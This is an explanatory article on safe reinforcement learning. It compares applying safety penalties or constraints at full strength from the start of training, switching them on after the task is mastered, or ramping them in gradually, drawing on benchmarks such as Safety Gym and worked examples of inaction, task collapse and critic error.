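# Adding safety penalties and norms gradually or all at once in reinforcement learning

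## What does it mean to add a safety term gradually or all at once?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network that controls a robot or a piece of software, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and comes to prefer the actions that brought more of it. Many jobs carry a requirement besides success, such as keeping clear of people or obeying a rule, and designers usually express it as a penalty, another number that counts against the agent. They can apply the penalty in full from the first step of training, or wait until the agent has learned the job and then add it all at once or gradually. These approaches can all aim at the same final objective, but the agent learns under different pressures in each.

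### A robot, a goal and some marked zones

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments. In one of them, a robot called Car has to reach a goal area on a cluttered floor. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling rear wheel. When it reaches the goal, the goal moves. The floor also has circular zones called hazards, which the robot can drive through because they are not solid.

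At each step, the robot reads its sensors (the state) and sets its two motors (the action). A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in a given state. The task reward is a small bonus for each bit of progress towards the goal and a larger one for reaching it. The cost is 1 on any step the robot spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise.

The return is the sum of task rewards over an episode, which here lasts 1,000 steps. Learning algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, so that a reward k steps away counts for γ to the power k. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.37 now. The expected return of a policy and its expected total cost are then the same sum over different numbers:

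$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Benchmarks tend to report undiscounted sums. Ray and colleagues capped the undiscounted cost sum at 25 per episode, which lets the robot spend 2.5% of its steps in hazards on average.

### A price or a limit

There are two standard ways to combine the numbers. The penalised objective subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate, the penalty weight λ:

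$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_C(\pi)$$

The constrained objective leaves the task reward alone and rules out policies that cost too much, where d is the cost limit:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward, one or more costs, and a limit for each cost.

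OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark explains the difference between a penalty and a constraint with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. With a penalty, the designer sets the fine and finds out afterwards how often the car crashes. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable crash rate instead, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it. The algorithm raises this fine, called a Lagrange multiplier, when the crash rate is above the limit and lowers it when the rate is below.

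Some made-up numbers show why this matters for schedules. Suppose the robot has only three habits open to it. Cutting through the hazards earns a return of 20 at a cost of 60, driving round them earns 15 at a cost of 10, and standing still earns 0 and costs 0. Under the penalised objective, cutting through is best while λ is below 0.1, the detour is best between 0.1 and 1.5, and above 1.5 the best thing the robot can do is stand still. The designer does not know these thresholds beforehand. With a limit of 25, by contrast, the constraint excludes the habit of always cutting through and leaves the detour as the best of the three. (Strictly, the robot could do slightly better by cutting through in three episodes out of ten, because the limit applies to an average: the expected cost is then exactly 25 and the return 16.5. No fixed weight singles out that mixture. At λ = 0.1 every blend of the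 two routes scores 14, and at any other weight some single habit wins.)

The agent's best habit can change abruptly no matter how slowly λ rises. Here it switches at λ = 0.1 and again at λ = 1.5.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements in deep learning generally, and accept penalties for soft preferences. They argue that in non-convex problems there may be no penalty coefficient whose solution also solves the constrained problem, and that even where one exists, testing each guess can take a full training run. Robotics has many soft preferences. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, point out that energy use and smoothness of motion have no natural threshold. Less energy and smoother motion are simply better, so they use weights to trade these terms off against the task.

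### What a schedule has to settle

A schedule is a plan for changing λ or d during training. The designer must choose which of them to change, in which direction, when to start, how fast to change it, and what triggers the change.

Freitag and colleagues move a weight. They train on task reward alone and then bring in the behavioural terms, using the combined reward

$$r_w=(1-w)\,r_{\text{base}}+w\,r_{\text{aux}}$$

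where the auxiliary part holds the penalties on things like jerky motion. Since the task part shrinks as w grows, w is not quite λ. Dividing by 1 − w gives the equivalent penalty weight, w/(1 − w), so that w = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 correspond to λ = 1/3, 1 and 3. A straight-line rise in w is therefore an accelerating rise in λ, which is easy to miss when comparing ramps across papers.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2023), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, change the limit instead. They describe training and deployment as two CMDPs that differ only in the limit d, which is at least as high in training as in deployment. Their method, CLiC, is a constraint curriculum that trains the agent under a sequence of limits that never increases and ends at the deployment limit. If training happens in a simulator, the initial limit can be infinite, so the agent starts with no constraint.

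The simplest trigger is a fixed number of steps, and Freitag and colleagues tried switching after 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000. They also tried triggers based on the agent's progress: a task reward above a set level, a low enough loss for the policy network, or a plateau in the task reward. The plateau rule fits a trend line to recent task reward and fires when the slope is nearly flat, but only if the agent's reward is at least 1.5 times what random actions earned. Without that condition, the rule could fire at the start of training, when reward is flat because the agent has not learned anything yet.

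The trigger can also include measured cost. The dynamic form of CLiC lowers the limit only after both return and cost have settled over a window of recent episodes. The static form lowers it along a preset linear, cosine or exponential curve, regardless of what the agent does. Shperberg and colleagues warn that the static form can keep the limit far above the agent's actual cost for many episodes.

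A safety term can be added in a single step or phased in over many. Freitag and colleagues tested instant transitions, as well as linear and cosine ones lasting 50,000 to 200,000 steps.

Both of these schedules run from loose to strict, but a schedule can also run from strict to loose. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trains walking robots inside a small permitted region around the upright pose and lets the region grow. A separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves the region. The comparison with the other schedules is only approximate, because *SafeExplorer* expands the set of states the learner may explore by itself rather than relaxing λ or d.

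### Three baselines that are easy to confuse

For a weight that only rises, one formula covers the cases that matter most. Let λ* be the target weight, T the step at which the penalty begins, and K the number of steps it takes to reach full strength:

$$\lambda_t=\lambda^{*}\cdot\min\Big(1,\;\max\Big(0,\;\frac{t-T}{K}\Big)\Big)$$

A penalty schedule can be described by T, the time when the penalty starts, and K, the time it takes to reach full strength. Applying the full penalty from the first step means T = 0 and K = 0. Switching it on abruptly after mastery also means K = 0, but T is the point where the agent can do the task. Ramping it up after mastery uses the same late T with K > 0.

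An experiment that compares a ramp after mastery with full penalty from step one changes both T and K. If the ramp does better, the reason may be the delay rather than the gradual rise. Only a comparison with an abrupt switch at the same T isolates the effect of gradualness, and few papers make it their main comparison. Freitag and colleagues' main results compare a 200,000-step linear ramp with the full reward from the start. They test the instant switch only in an ablation, a side experiment that varies one component of the method.

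In *CRAX*, a newer and much faster benchmark in the Safety Gym tradition, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) train an agent without constraints for half the available steps, then hand its network to a constrained algorithm for the other half. They compare this with constrained training throughout. The handover is close to an abrupt switch, though it happens at a fixed time, which on the hardest levels may not coincide with the agent mastering the task. They also test a curriculum, but it is gradual in a different sense, because it moves through difficulty levels (with more hazards, for example, or tighter height limits) while d stays at 25.

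### How the failures look in the data

Task collapse is an agent's loss of an existing skill after a safety term is added. It is measured as the drop in task return from just before the change to some later point, preferably as a share of the earlier return. A good report also gives the recovery time, since a dip that lasts only a few thousand steps is a different problem from a permanent loss. The measure has to use task return alone, because total reward falls as soon as a penalty is added, even if the robot drives exactly as before.

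Some drop in return is also legitimate. In the made-up example, moving from the short cut to the detour lowers the return from 20 to 15, but safety requires that drop, so it isn't a collapse. The fair comparison is with the return a good policy can achieve within the limit.

Oscillation occurs when cost repeatedly swings above and below the limit. It is measured by the size of the swings and how often cost crosses the limit. The average cost does not reveal oscillation, because a run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same mean as one that stays at 25. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls oscillation a broadly recognised challenge even for methods with a single multiplier.

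An inactive policy keeps cost low by not attempting the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) describes agents that trained on the full reward from the start and got stuck optimising the constraints alone. Inaction can be measured directly as the share of episodes with no attempt, but this requires defining an attempt, for example as moving more than some distance towards the goal. Papers more often report only return and cost, so readers have to infer whether the agent attempted the task. When Ray and colleagues trained Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo, with an adaptive penalty on top of the algorithm PPO, it ended with a normalised return of 0.0 and almost no excess cost. A robot that stands still could produce those results, but so could one that thrashes about and never learns to walk.

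Collapse and inaction can overlap. An agent that could drive, received a penalty and now stays parked shows both. An agent that never learned to drive shows only inaction. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, lists two likely causes for what it calls a "uselessly conservative" policy: a multiplier that has grown too large, or a cost critic that overestimates risk. (A critic is the network that estimates the future reward or cost of an action.)

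### Safe at the end, or safe along the way

A final policy can stay within the limit even if there were many violations during training. Ray and colleagues therefore report the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the total number of steps, as well as the final policy's return and cost. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit.

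Tomilin and colleagues average, over all of training, only the amount by which cost exceeds the limit d, then divide by d. A score of 0 means no violation, and 0.5 means an average overshoot of half the limit. On a task in which a simulated humanoid must run below a set speed, four constrained methods all finished within the limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. One of these, P3O, had an average overshoot greater than the limit itself.

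Neither figure shows how violations cluster. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) argues that a cost total treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and proposes tracking the longest unbroken run of costly steps. For example, a robot that clips the edge of 25 hazards for one step each has the same total as one that stays inside a single hazard for 25 steps.

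How much safety violations during training matter depends on where training happens. In a simulator a crash damages nothing, so a loose start does no harm. On a physical robot each fall can break hardware, which is why Daneshmand and colleagues count falls during training separately from final reward. A loose-to-strict schedule permits extra violations early in exchange for better exploration, so a table of final results will always make it look better than it is.

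### The test bed and the base algorithms

Safety Gym combines three robots (Point, Car and Doggo) with three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box. Each combination has two constrained difficulty levels, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes every episode so that agents cannot memorise a route. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) and CRAX keep the same CMDP set-up.

Most experiments on schedules modify one of four algorithms.

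- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns from fresh experience and clips each update so that the new policy stays near the old one.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from a stored buffer of past experience and adds a bonus for keeping actions varied.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) also learns from a buffer, and trains two critics and trusts the lower estimate.
- CPO (constrained policy optimisation) looks, at each update, for the best small policy change that keeps estimated cost within the limit.

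Freitag and colleagues store the task reward and the auxiliary reward separately in the replay buffer, so when a weight changes, SAC and TD3 can recompute the total reward for old experience. PPO discards its old experience and has to gather more.

Despite its name, constrained policy optimization (CPO) did not reliably keep costs within the limit in Safety Gym. Across the 18 environments, CPO had 0.78 of unconstrained PPO's return and 0.59 of its excess cost, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had 0.24 of the return and 0.03 of the excess cost. The exact figures deserve little weight because Ray and colleagues ran three random seeds per environment and tuned by hand, but the gap in excess cost is large. Shperberg and colleagues built their published test of CLiC on CPO, so their baseline is an algorithm that already had trouble meeting a fixed limit.

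## Why does a full penalty from the first step often teach an agent to do nothing?

In the made-up example of the robot among the hazards, standing still became the best policy once the penalty weight λ passed 1.5. That threshold applies to a robot that can already drive round the hazards. At the start of training, the robot earns less reward and hits more hazards when it tries, so standing still scores higher than driving at a much lower penalty weight.

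### The break-even weight

Suppose that in each episode an agent either attempts its task or idles. An attempt succeeds with probability q, and success pays a reward of 1. The attempt also has an expected cost c(q), which depends on the agent's skill. Idling earns nothing and costs nothing. Leaving discounting aside, an attempt is worth q − λc(q), so trying beats idling only if

$$\lambda<\frac{q}{c(q)}$$

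| | Success rate q | Expected cost c | Trying pays while λ is below | Value of trying at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.05 | 2 | 0.025 | −1.95 |
| Half-trained | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.45 | −0.6 |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 |

The expert's break-even weight is 120 times the novice's. The middle row assumes that cost falls in a straight line as success rises (c = 2.1 − 2q). On the same assumption, an agent breaks even with doing nothing at a 70% success rate when λ = 1, and at 17.5% when λ = 0.1.

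The agent can only get to 70% by practising, and the penalty discourages practice. Let p be the probability that the agent attempts the task at all. Its expected penalised return J, and the way J responds to more attempts and to more skill, are

$$J=p\,\big(q-\lambda c(q)\big) \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=q-\lambda c(q) \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=p\,\big(1-\lambda c'(q)\big)$$

For the novice at λ = 1, the derivative with respect to p is −1.95, so a learner that follows the gradient makes fewer attempts. The derivative with respect to q is positive because cost falls with skill, but it is proportional to p, so it shrinks to zero as the attempts stop. If skill passes the break-even point before the attempts stop, p starts to rise again and the early penalty does no lasting harm. Otherwise, the agent stays idle. A full penalty from the first step therefore fails often but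 not always.

This condition is a reason to tie λ to the agent's competence rather than to the number of training steps. A designer could estimate q and c from recent attempts and set λ to half of q/c until λ reaches its target. With a target of 1, λ would be 0.0125 for the novice, about 0.23 for the half-trained agent and 1 for the expert. A schedule based on training steps can raise λ too quickly for a slow learner. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a break-even weight of 0.2, so if the schedule has already raised λ to 0.5, the gradient pushes the agent back towards idling.

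Some tasks give a novice more reason to act. Many robot benchmarks reward partial progress, so a novice receives more reward than its success rate suggests. If idling reduces the return by b, for instance through a small negative reward at each step, the condition becomes λ < (q + b)/c(q), and b = 0.5 raises the novice's break-even weight from 0.025 to 0.275.

Agents can also break safety limits more often as they become more skilled. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, capped the average speed of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier never broke the cap in the first 100,000 steps because it had not yet learned to run, so a penalty on speed would barely affect it at that stage. By a million steps, it had broken the cap in 108 episodes.

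### A trap or the best policy

At λ = 1 the novice idles, although an expert under the same objective would earn 0.6. The novice cannot reach this better policy by small improvements, but a penalty schedule can help it get there. At λ = 4 even the expert would earn 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so idling is the best of these policies. A schedule that ends at λ = 4 cannot cure the inaction, because the earlier weights do not change the final objective.

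A researcher can test whether an idle agent is in a trap by scoring a policy that can do the task, perhaps one trained without the penalty, with the penalty at full weight. If that policy scores higher than idling, the agent is in a trap. If it scores lower, the question stays open, because a more careful policy might still beat idling.

An agent can learn to do nothing in Continuous Mountain Car, a standard small test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Reaching the flag earns a reward of 100, and each step incurs a penalty of 0.1 times the square of the acceleration. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a car that reaches the flag early always ends with a positive total reward, even at full throttle. But until the car has reached the flag once, q is zero in its experience. The break-even weight is then also zero, so any energy penalty, however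 small, favours stopping.

In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran 1,000 trials per method on this problem. DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, reached the flag within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials when it explored by adding noise to its actions, and in 42% when it added noise to its network. A method that explored without using the reward reached the flag in fewer than 4,000 steps on average. The penalty here is for energy use rather than safety, but it enters the objective in the same way.

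The penalty may not be the only cause, though. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, showed that DDPG can settle on a poor solution in a deterministic environment simply because rewards are rare. Colas and colleagues varied the exploration method but not the penalty, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the penalty from that of rare rewards.

Doing nothing can be the optimal policy under a full penalty, as in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). The agents in that paper are penalized for actions that change their ability to pursue other, randomly generated goals. In its gridworlds, reaching the goal square ends the episode, and with it the ability to pursue anything else. The scaled penalty for that step is 1, so with a penalty weight of λ, the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, that reward is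 negative and the agent never finishes the task. Poor exploration cannot explain this, because the agents acted at random for the first 4,000 of their 6,000 training episodes. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent becomes effective, and *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such penalties, also proposes starting with a very high penalty weight and reducing it.

### Experiments that turn up the strictness

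The most direct evidence on early penalties comes from *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained CPO on AdroitHandPen, in which a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a target orientation. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1 and the hand cannot recover it, so the cost limit is the share of episodes in which a drop is acceptable. At lower limits, the hand dropped the pen less often but did the task worse. At a limit of 0.01, it learned nothing about the task and did not move.

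Mani and colleagues attribute this to primacy bias, a tendency to overfit to early experience. Early in training, an agent fails often and comes to overestimate the risk everywhere. It then explores less, so it never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. Resetting the agent during training is an existing remedy for primacy bias, but when Mani and colleagues tried it with DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action, the agent failed far more often during training and did not perform significantly better.

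The explanation is plausible, but the pen experiment does not isolate it from other causes. A policy that drops the pen in 5% of its attempts can make an attempt in at most one episode out of five without exceeding a limit of 0.01. If the agent cannot learn a policy that drops the pen much less often, it must do almost nothing to meet the limit, and its early experience has little to do with the inaction. Mani and colleagues had to relax the limit to 0.1 for their main experiments on this task because the agent learned nothing with a limit of 0.

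Ma and colleagues varied a different kind of penalty, in an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. They add κ times a measure of the model's uncertainty to each predicted cost. Raising κ makes unfamiliar actions look costly, so it discourages exploration more directly than raising the penalty weight λ, which makes every cost count for more. They tried fixed κ values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 on HalfCheetah and on Car-Racing, where the car incurs a cost whenever its wheels skid and the limit is 0. At κ = 10 the agent failed to learn the task in either environment. At 0 and 0.1 it kept breaking the limits.

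The best results came from adjusting κ after every episode, in proportion to the gap between measured cost and the limit:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\kappa_t+\alpha\,\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)$$

On Car-Racing, this rule can never lower κ, because d is 0 and cost is never negative. The adaptive run there was in effect a ramp driven by measured cost. In a separate test on 100 random gridworlds, the adaptive version came close to the best possible return with no violations. The values of κ it settled on differed widely across worlds, so no single value fixed beforehand would have worked well for all of them.

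Car-Racing also produced what looks like a trapped agent. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a return of −3.2 after 200,000 steps, worse than the 3.9 that random actions earned. After a million steps the return was still −3.2 and the cost was 0. The count of episodes with a violation had not moved either: it was 101.3, averaged over runs, at both points. So the agent had become perfectly safe early on and learned nothing afterwards. The adaptive-κ agent reached a return of 21.7 at a cost of 0.4, which shows that useful driving with almost no skidding was possible. (Strictly, a limit of 0 rules out that policy as well.)

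Sweeps over fixed penalty weights show the same pattern in less detail. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) found that a weight of λ = 1 worked well in a highway-driving task. Weights of 5 and 10 gave results close to those of a method that allows no violations, and a weight of 0.001 was much like having no penalty.

### How small a penalty is enough?

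If too much penalty stops an agent from learning, the natural choice is the smallest penalty that still makes the final policy safe. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive one for tasks in which entering an unsafe state ends the episode. With R_MIN and R_MAX as the lowest and highest rewards per step, their Minmax penalty is

$$\bar R_{\text{MIN}}=\min\Big\{R_{\text{MIN}},\;(R_{\text{MIN}}-R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

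D is the largest expected number of steps that any policy under consideration takes to end an episode. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and falls towards 0 as outcomes depend more on chance. The penalty therefore needs to be larger when episodes are long or when the agent has little control over whether they end safely.

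Their smallest example shows why. An agent loses 1 unit of reward per step, and the goal is two steps away, but an unsafe state is only one step away. Without an extra penalty, the agent loses the least reward by entering the unsafe state. It prefers the goal once entering the unsafe state loses it more than 2 units, which matches the formula.

According to the theorem, any penalty beyond this value makes the optimal policy minimise the chance of an unsafe ending, whatever the task rewards are, and any smaller penalty fails. The second claim looks too strong, because a smaller penalty sometimes sufficed in a noisier version of the same example. The formula is better read as giving a penalty that is certainly large enough.

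Together with the break-even condition, this gives the penalty a floor, below which the final policy is unsafe, and a ceiling of q/c(q), above which the agent earns more by idling. If the floor lies above the novice's ceiling but below the expert's, a schedule can help. If it lies above the expert's ceiling too, no penalty gives both safety and task success. The ceiling doesn't arise in ROSARL, because the proof considers only policies that are certain to end the episode and treats idling forever as infinitely bad. A large penalty in that setting slows training instead. On a small gridworld with lava, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties up to 5 and found that larger ones lengthened training, while small ones left the agent walking into the lava.

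In practice, their algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's predictions of future reward. The estimate starts at 0 and grows as the gap between the highest and lowest predictions widens, so the penalty is light while the agent has learned little and heavier later. They tested this on a harder version of Safety Gym's goal task, in which any collision ends the episode. Adding the learned penalty to TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, dramatically reduced the failure rate but also somewhat lowered the return.

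The baselines in that test, CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, both trained with a cost limit of 0 from the first step, but neither learned to do nothing. They kept driving towards the goal and colliding. The task rewards every bit of progress, which may be enough to keep an untrained agent moving. A strict limit also has little effect if the algorithm fails to enforce it.

### Escaping the trap without a schedule

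It may be just as effective to leave λ alone and change what the agent perceives or how it explores.

Mani and colleagues give the clearest demonstration, using a gridworld called Island Navigation, where an agent must cross an island to reach a goal. Stepping into water ends the episode with a heavy penalty. A DQN agent that received only the picture of the grid learned to rate every square as dangerous, and moved back and forth between two or three squares near its start until time ran out. When they added the distance to the nearest water to its input, the agent learned to reach the goal. The penalty and the best policy were the same in both runs, so the first agent was stuck in a policy worse than the best one available.

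Such a number is rarely available in real tasks, so their method learns a substitute. A second network, trained on the agent's own past episodes, predicts from the current state how many steps away the next unsafe state is likely to be. The agent receives this prediction along with its usual input. On the pen task, CPO's return rose from 4,154 to 7,176 and its failures during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. In a driving simulator, its success rate rose from 9% to 47%. Results varied widely across the five seeds (the 47% has a standard deviation of 34 points), and some other algorithms gained much less. The network also predicts only a limited number of steps ahead, so it would rate the entrance to a long one-way road towards danger as safe.

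Better exploration can have a similar effect. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two routes to a goal. The short route usually has a cost of 2, but the cost is 20 when a guard is there. The long route always has a cost of 4. The limit of 5 applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long route meets it. A risk-averse version of SAC often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long route and so never explored it properly.

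To fix this, they have the agent explore with optimistic estimates, high for reward and low for cost, wherever its critics disagree. The share of runs that found the long route rose from 60% to 100% when the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, and from 30% to 80% when it appeared in 10%. On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where the baseline was not stuck, the gains were small. The method has its own schedule, since the optimistic exploration fades to zero over training. They also had to place a small bonus along the long route to get agents to explore it.

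A designer can also block dangerous actions instead of penalizing them. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) observes that low collision penalties lead to reckless movement and high ones discourage exploration. Its system learns which actions lead to failure and replaces each proposed action with the nearest one it classifies as acceptable. This reduces the penalties a novice incurs before it has any skill, and so raises its break-even weight. In the paper's obstacle-avoidance tasks, the agents earned higher rewards in fewer iterations than with plain PPO. But the system needs examples of failures before it can rule them out, and an environment that can be reset to chosen states. *Guardian* (2025) instead assumes a fixed external rule that classifies each action in each state as permissible or not. If someone can write that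 rule, this removes the trade-off between penalty and reward.

Mani and McCarthy and their colleagues compared their methods with agents under the same limits, not with a ramped penalty, so their results show that an agent can escape the trap without a schedule, but not which remedy works better or needs fewer resources. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for full strictness from the start in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm plans with a set of plausible models of the environment and accepts only behaviour that meets the constraints in all of them. They prove that, under regularity conditions, the agent has a high probability of staying safe throughout learning and still reaching a near-optimal policy in finite time. They also report safe and efficient exploration in simulation and on real robots.

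## What goes wrong when a full penalty is switched on after the task is mastered?

An expert agent can bear a heavier penalty than a novice before idling becomes its best option, which is a reason to wait until the task is mastered before switching on the full penalty. But by then the agent's networks have been trained only on the old objective, so the switch makes the critic's estimates wrong at once and can push the policy into situations it has never had to handle.

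### The critic's estimates are suddenly wrong

Suppose a trained robot earns a task reward of 2 per step and incurs an average cost of 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady amount per step adds up to 100 times that amount, so the critic has learned to predict about 200. Now the designer raises λ from 0 to 10. The correct value V changes by

$$\Delta V=-\Delta\lambda\cdot\frac{c}{1-\gamma}=-10\cdot\frac{0.1}{1-0.99}=-100$$

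The robot drives exactly as it did a moment ago, yet the critic's prediction is off by 100.

The critic needs time to correct this, because it learns partly from its own predictions. Its training target for a state is the reward on the next step plus 0.99 times its current estimate for the next state. Right after the switch, that estimate hasn't changed yet, so the target falls by only 1. With perfect updates, the estimate would fall by 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ) after n rounds, which is 63 after 100 rounds and 90 after 230. Real critics take longer, because they learn from samples and often compute their targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. Recomputing the rewards of stored experience corrects the data, but the critic still has to relearn from it.

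A linear ramp over 200,000 steps lowers the correct value by the same 100, but by only 0.5 every 1,000 steps, so a critic that lags by 10,000 steps is wrong by about 5.

An error of 100 does harm mainly because the critic corrects some estimates before others. If the error were the same for every action, their ranking would not change. Suppose the robot can take a corridor it uses all the time or one it has rarely tried, and both are equally good under the new objective. Most of the new data comes from the familiar corridor, so its estimate falls faster. If that estimate has fallen by 60 while the other has fallen by 10, the unfamiliar corridor looks better by 50 points, and the policy starts to prefer it.

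*Zero Collapse* (2026) shows a critic misleading a policy in this way on a task whose reward jumps at a threshold. Near the point where learning collapsed, the critic ranked the actions on either side of the threshold in the wrong order. This was one diagnostic run with no safety penalty, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often switching on a penalty triggers it.

### Two critics instead of one

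A designer can avoid most of this relearning by training one critic on the task reward and another on the cost. The agent combines their estimates only when it updates its policy:

$$Q(s,a)=Q_R(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_C(s,a)$$

In the example, the reward critic predicts 200 and the cost critic predicts 10. The combined value is 200 at λ = 0 and 100 at λ = 10, and neither network has to change. This works only if the cost critic has been learning since the task phase, so the designer has to record costs during that phase even though they don't affect the policy yet.

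The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the pair of critics as the usual design in safe reinforcement learning. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses this design because λ may change rapidly. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends it to one critic for the reward and one for each constraint. Each critic then needs to adjust only to changes in the agent's behaviour.

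Those changes can still be large, and the cost critic may be too inaccurate to guide them. Its errors have no effect while λ is 0, but at λ = 10, an error of 2 in its estimate shifts the combined value by 20. Its training data also come from a policy that was trained without regard to cost. The data therefore include few examples of careful behaviour, and the critic may estimate the cost of the actions the agent now needs poorly. A ramp allows time to collect those examples while the critic's errors still have little effect.

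Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that critic errors can distort the balance between reward and cost even when the penalty is part of the reward from the start. They ran SAC and TD3 on 24 Safety Gym configurations. Both algorithms did worse as the cost weight grew, and typically earned high task reward only when cost was nearly ignored. Markowitz and colleagues attribute this to value errors that affect the reward and cost terms unequally, making the agent overemphasise one of them. Periodically resetting the networks helped but did not fully solve the problem. The agents learned a single combined value, so the experiment does not show how well separate critics for reward and cost would have worked.

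When the penalty is adaptive, the algorithm may also use the cost critic's estimate to set the Lagrange multiplier. Any bias in that estimate then affects both the direction of the policy update and the strength of the penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) avoids this by adjusting the multiplier based on the cost the agent actually incurs in each training episode.

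Even if the reward and cost critics are both perfect, switching on the full penalty suddenly changes the direction of the policy's updates. The combined gradient can also be up to 11 times as large at λ = 10 as at λ = 0 if the reward and cost gradients are about the same size. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ, which limits the size of the update without changing the best policy. At λ = 10, this gives the task a weight of 1/11 and the cost a weight of 10/11, so the policy still switches abruptly from following only the task reward to following mostly the cost.

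### A small change can ruin a trained policy

A policy learns to act well in the states it visits. When it starts choosing different actions, it reaches different states, where its behaviour may be close to arbitrary. It then makes more mistakes, which take it further from familiar states. Even if a changed policy has only a 1% chance per step of straying from familiar states, its chance of completing 100 steps without straying is 37%.

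In *Simple Flow Gradient*, Tang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how small a change can harm a trained policy. Their robot had learned a long, precise insertion task by imitating demonstrations, and succeeded about half the time. They moved its network's weights in the direction given by a well-trained critic, then tested the robot without further training. A step equal to 0.01% of the weights' overall size halved the success rate.

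However, the policy could move far from its starting point, and one training run that ended well finished hundreds of times further away. The direction of the step also mattered. Random changes to the weights did less harm than changes based on the critic, even when both altered the robot's actions by the same amount.

In full training runs from the same starting policy, success dropped to zero within the first few evaluations. When the agent kept the original demonstrations in its training data and an extra term pulled its actions towards them, success stayed at zero for between a fifth and a third of the run, then recovered to 50–60%. With the demonstrations in the data but without the extra term, success stayed at zero for about half the run. Without the demonstrations in the data, it never recovered.

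All of these runs kept the task reward, but the robot received it only when it succeeded. A policy that never succeeds gets no task reward to learn from, so keeping the reward does not guarantee recovery.

A learning rate 150 times smaller shortened the collapse but did not prevent it. Success still fell at the start and stayed low for 150,000 to 250,000 steps, then climbed to 85% by a million steps, compared with 60% for the runs with the extra pull. The early updates were still too large, changing the actions eight times as much as later ones did. Tang and colleagues therefore limit the change in behaviour directly. After each episode, they compare the old and new actions on a fixed set of states and shrink the update if the difference is too large. The policy can still change a lot over many episodes. On seven manipulation tasks, this method reached an average completion score of 0.98,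 compared with 0.93 for the best alternative.

These experiments show that a strong new training signal can destroy a skill in a few updates and that limiting each update can prevent this, but none of them involved a safety penalty. Raising a penalty gradually is an indirect way to impose a similar limit.

### PACT: raising the penalty in steps

*PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) applied this idea to safety. It starts with robot policies that have already learned their tasks from demonstrations and trains them to avoid dangerous contact. These are diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. During the safety phase, the robot has no demonstrations or task reward. It has only its own trial runs and cost functions that measure, for instance, how badly a gripper is lined up with an object.

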